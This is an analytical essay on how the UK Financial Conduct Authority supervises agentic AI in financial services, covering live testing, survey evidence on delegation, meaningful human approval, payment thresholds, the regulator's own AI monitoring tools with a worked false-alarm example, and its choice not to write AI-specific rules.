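The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) lets firms try out AI under its supervision. For its AI Live Testing programme, it planned to take two groups of about five to ten firms, starting work with the first in October 2025, and promised to publish an evaluation after about a year (FCA, 2025). NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were also working with the regulator to prepare trials of agents with retail customers, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). By October 2026, applications to the FCA's testing services had risen by about 50% in a year and included several for pilots of agentic payments.

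Trials like these are good at finding common mistakes, but they are much less useful for rare ones. If an agent makes 3,000 payments in a pilot without a serious error, its true error rate could still be as high as

3 / 3,000 = 0.1%

at the usual 95% confidence level. A bank whose agents made a million payments a day could then have 1,000 serious errors a day. A trial with a few firms also cannot show what happens when millions of agents react to the same news.

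### How much firms are delegating

Mills wants the FCA to track how quickly firms move from using AI as a helper to letting it act. A Bank of England and FCA survey published on 26 October gives a starting point. The Legal 500 reports that 86% of the 196 responding firms use AI, up from 75% in 2024, although both the questions and the mix of firms had changed. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out.

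Most of these firms therefore seem to be at the stages where Mills thinks accountability still works. The firms that completed the full survey may not be typical, so this is weak evidence about the whole industry. The previous survey came out in November 2024, and a two-year wait for the next one would be long if firms start handing decisions to AI quickly.

A week before the survey, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, as a parliamentary committee had recommended. The publication includes 20 short case studies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). One firm used AI to improve its replies to complaints and tested the new wording on customers first. Other firms introduced AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, and their staff had no clear way to report problems that arose,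 according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026).

The FCA accepts that firms may not always be able to explain a complex system in technical detail. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), it instead wants customers to know when a firm is using AI, what the AI's limits are and what they can do if something goes wrong, and it wants firms to be able to demonstrate good outcomes. This is a sensible response to the capability gap when outcomes appear quickly, as with complaints or fraud checks, but it helps far less with a 30-year pension plan.

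### When approval becomes a formality

The October guidance also calls for meaningful human oversight, not a box-ticking exercise. Mills explains that oversight can fail when reviewers have too much to check, lack the right information or trust the AI too readily. A record of approvals may not show whether a reviewer read each payment or simply approved everything.

A firm could test how well its reviewers catch errors by secretly adding 100 faulty payments to the queue, with software to stop any from going through. If reviewers caught 95, the firm would have reason to trust their approval, but if they caught only 20, it would have found a problem that never appears in its ordinary records. The FCA could ask for these results, which would be more informative than a description of the approval process.

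The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, published draft practices for adopting AI in June 2026. One is to require human approval for actions above set thresholds. This is more concrete than the FCA's approach, which leaves each firm to decide where it needs a person. A supervisor can also easily check whether a firm has complied with the threshold rule.

However, a threshold does not protect against small errors that affect many people. If an agent overcharged 100,000 customers by £20 each, the total would be £2 million, but each charge would be far below any sensible limit. Firms would need a second threshold for the combined effect of similar actions. Mills finds that global standard-setters are not yet trying to write comprehensive standards for AI, so the draft is unlikely to settle the matter internationally soon.

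### A supervisor that uses AI

Mills argues that the FCA cannot rely on periodic reports and meetings alone to supervise firms that run on AI. He recommends giving the regulator its own AI agents, which could sort firms' submissions, test their evidence, draft requests for information and look for patterns across the market. Human supervisors would still decide whether to intervene. In his terms, the FCA's staff could be consultants or approvers but should not become observers.

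The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is building AI tools to help oversee 60,000 legal and accounting firms, whose money-laundering controls it will supervise from 2028, according to National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026). A separate agent, which the FCA calls a "first responder", will monitor about 9,000 small firms in wholesale markets. The regulator receives a billion rows of market data a day, far more than its staff could read.

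Using AI in this way gives the FCA the same oversight problem as the firms. As an invented example, suppose 1% of the 60,000 firms, or 600, are breaking the rules, and a tool flags 90% of those and 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 540 rule-breakers and 2,970 honest firms. False alarms often outnumber correct ones when wrongdoing is rare.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Firms breaking the rules | 540 | 60 |
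| Honest firms | 2,970 | 56,430 |

Only 15% of the 3,510 flagged firms have done anything wrong. A supervisor who works through them will soon get used to dismissing alerts, and will dismiss some of the real ones too. Her review also can't catch the 60 firms that the tool missed, because she never sees them.

The FCA could inspect some unflagged firms at random. If the tool misses a tenth of all offenders, inspecting 500 of these firms would probably turn up one offender or none, which would be reassuring but would not prove much. If the tool misses half, the same inspections would find two or three on average. Random checks can therefore reveal a tool that is failing badly, but measuring a good tool's miss rate accurately would take thousands of inspections.

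The regulator should also avoid relying on the same model as the firms it supervises, since both could then miss the same problems. Mills does not discuss this risk in detail, but he says the FCA's AI must meet the standards the FCA sets for firms. He also warns that constant monitoring could discourage firms from taking reasonable risks, and that small firms may struggle to supply the required data.

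### Why the FCA is not writing a new rulebook

The FCA's main reason for not introducing rules specific to AI is that the technology changes too quickly. Rathi gave this reason in December 2025, saying that AI changes "every three to six months", according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Financial Services* (2025). In a speech the following June, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, Rathi (2026) said that legislation "will never keep up" and that traditional rule-making would no longer work in some areas. In the FCA's announcement of the Mills Review, its chair, Ashley Alder, also credits the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime with helping the regulator to keep pace.

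There is a good case for keeping the existing rules. A detailed rule about how to test a language model could be out of date before it took effect, while a duty to deliver good outcomes applies to next year's agents without amendment. Firms also told Mills that they wanted help interpreting the existing rules, not different ones. Their view deserves some weight because they have to apply the rules, although they have an interest in avoiding stricter ones.

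The speed at which AI changes is an argument against technical rules, but other new rules would apply whichever model an agent used. Examples are a customer's right to cancel an agent's permission and a limit on how much money an agent can move in a day without her approval. If Parliament extended such rules to assistants outside the regulator's perimeter, they could protect the people who use those assistants too.

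Rathi gives the example of "buy now, pay later" loans, which took about six years to come within the FCA's perimeter. He points out that the FCA intervened before then, but the example still shows how long people can use a popular product without the full protection of regulation. Agents may spread faster than those loans did.

Much then depends on when the FCA decides that guidance is no longer enough. In December 2025 Rathi said it would step in for "egregious failures that are not dealt with". A bias that costs each household £30 a year might never look egregious, even if it affected millions of households. The FCA has since taken a firmer line, saying that firms will have to report significant AI failures and near-misses, and threatening action in its November statement against companies that offer regulated services without permission. Near-miss reports could give the FCA much earlier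 warning, but only if firms notice the near-misses, which will become harder as their staff move from making decisions to observing them.
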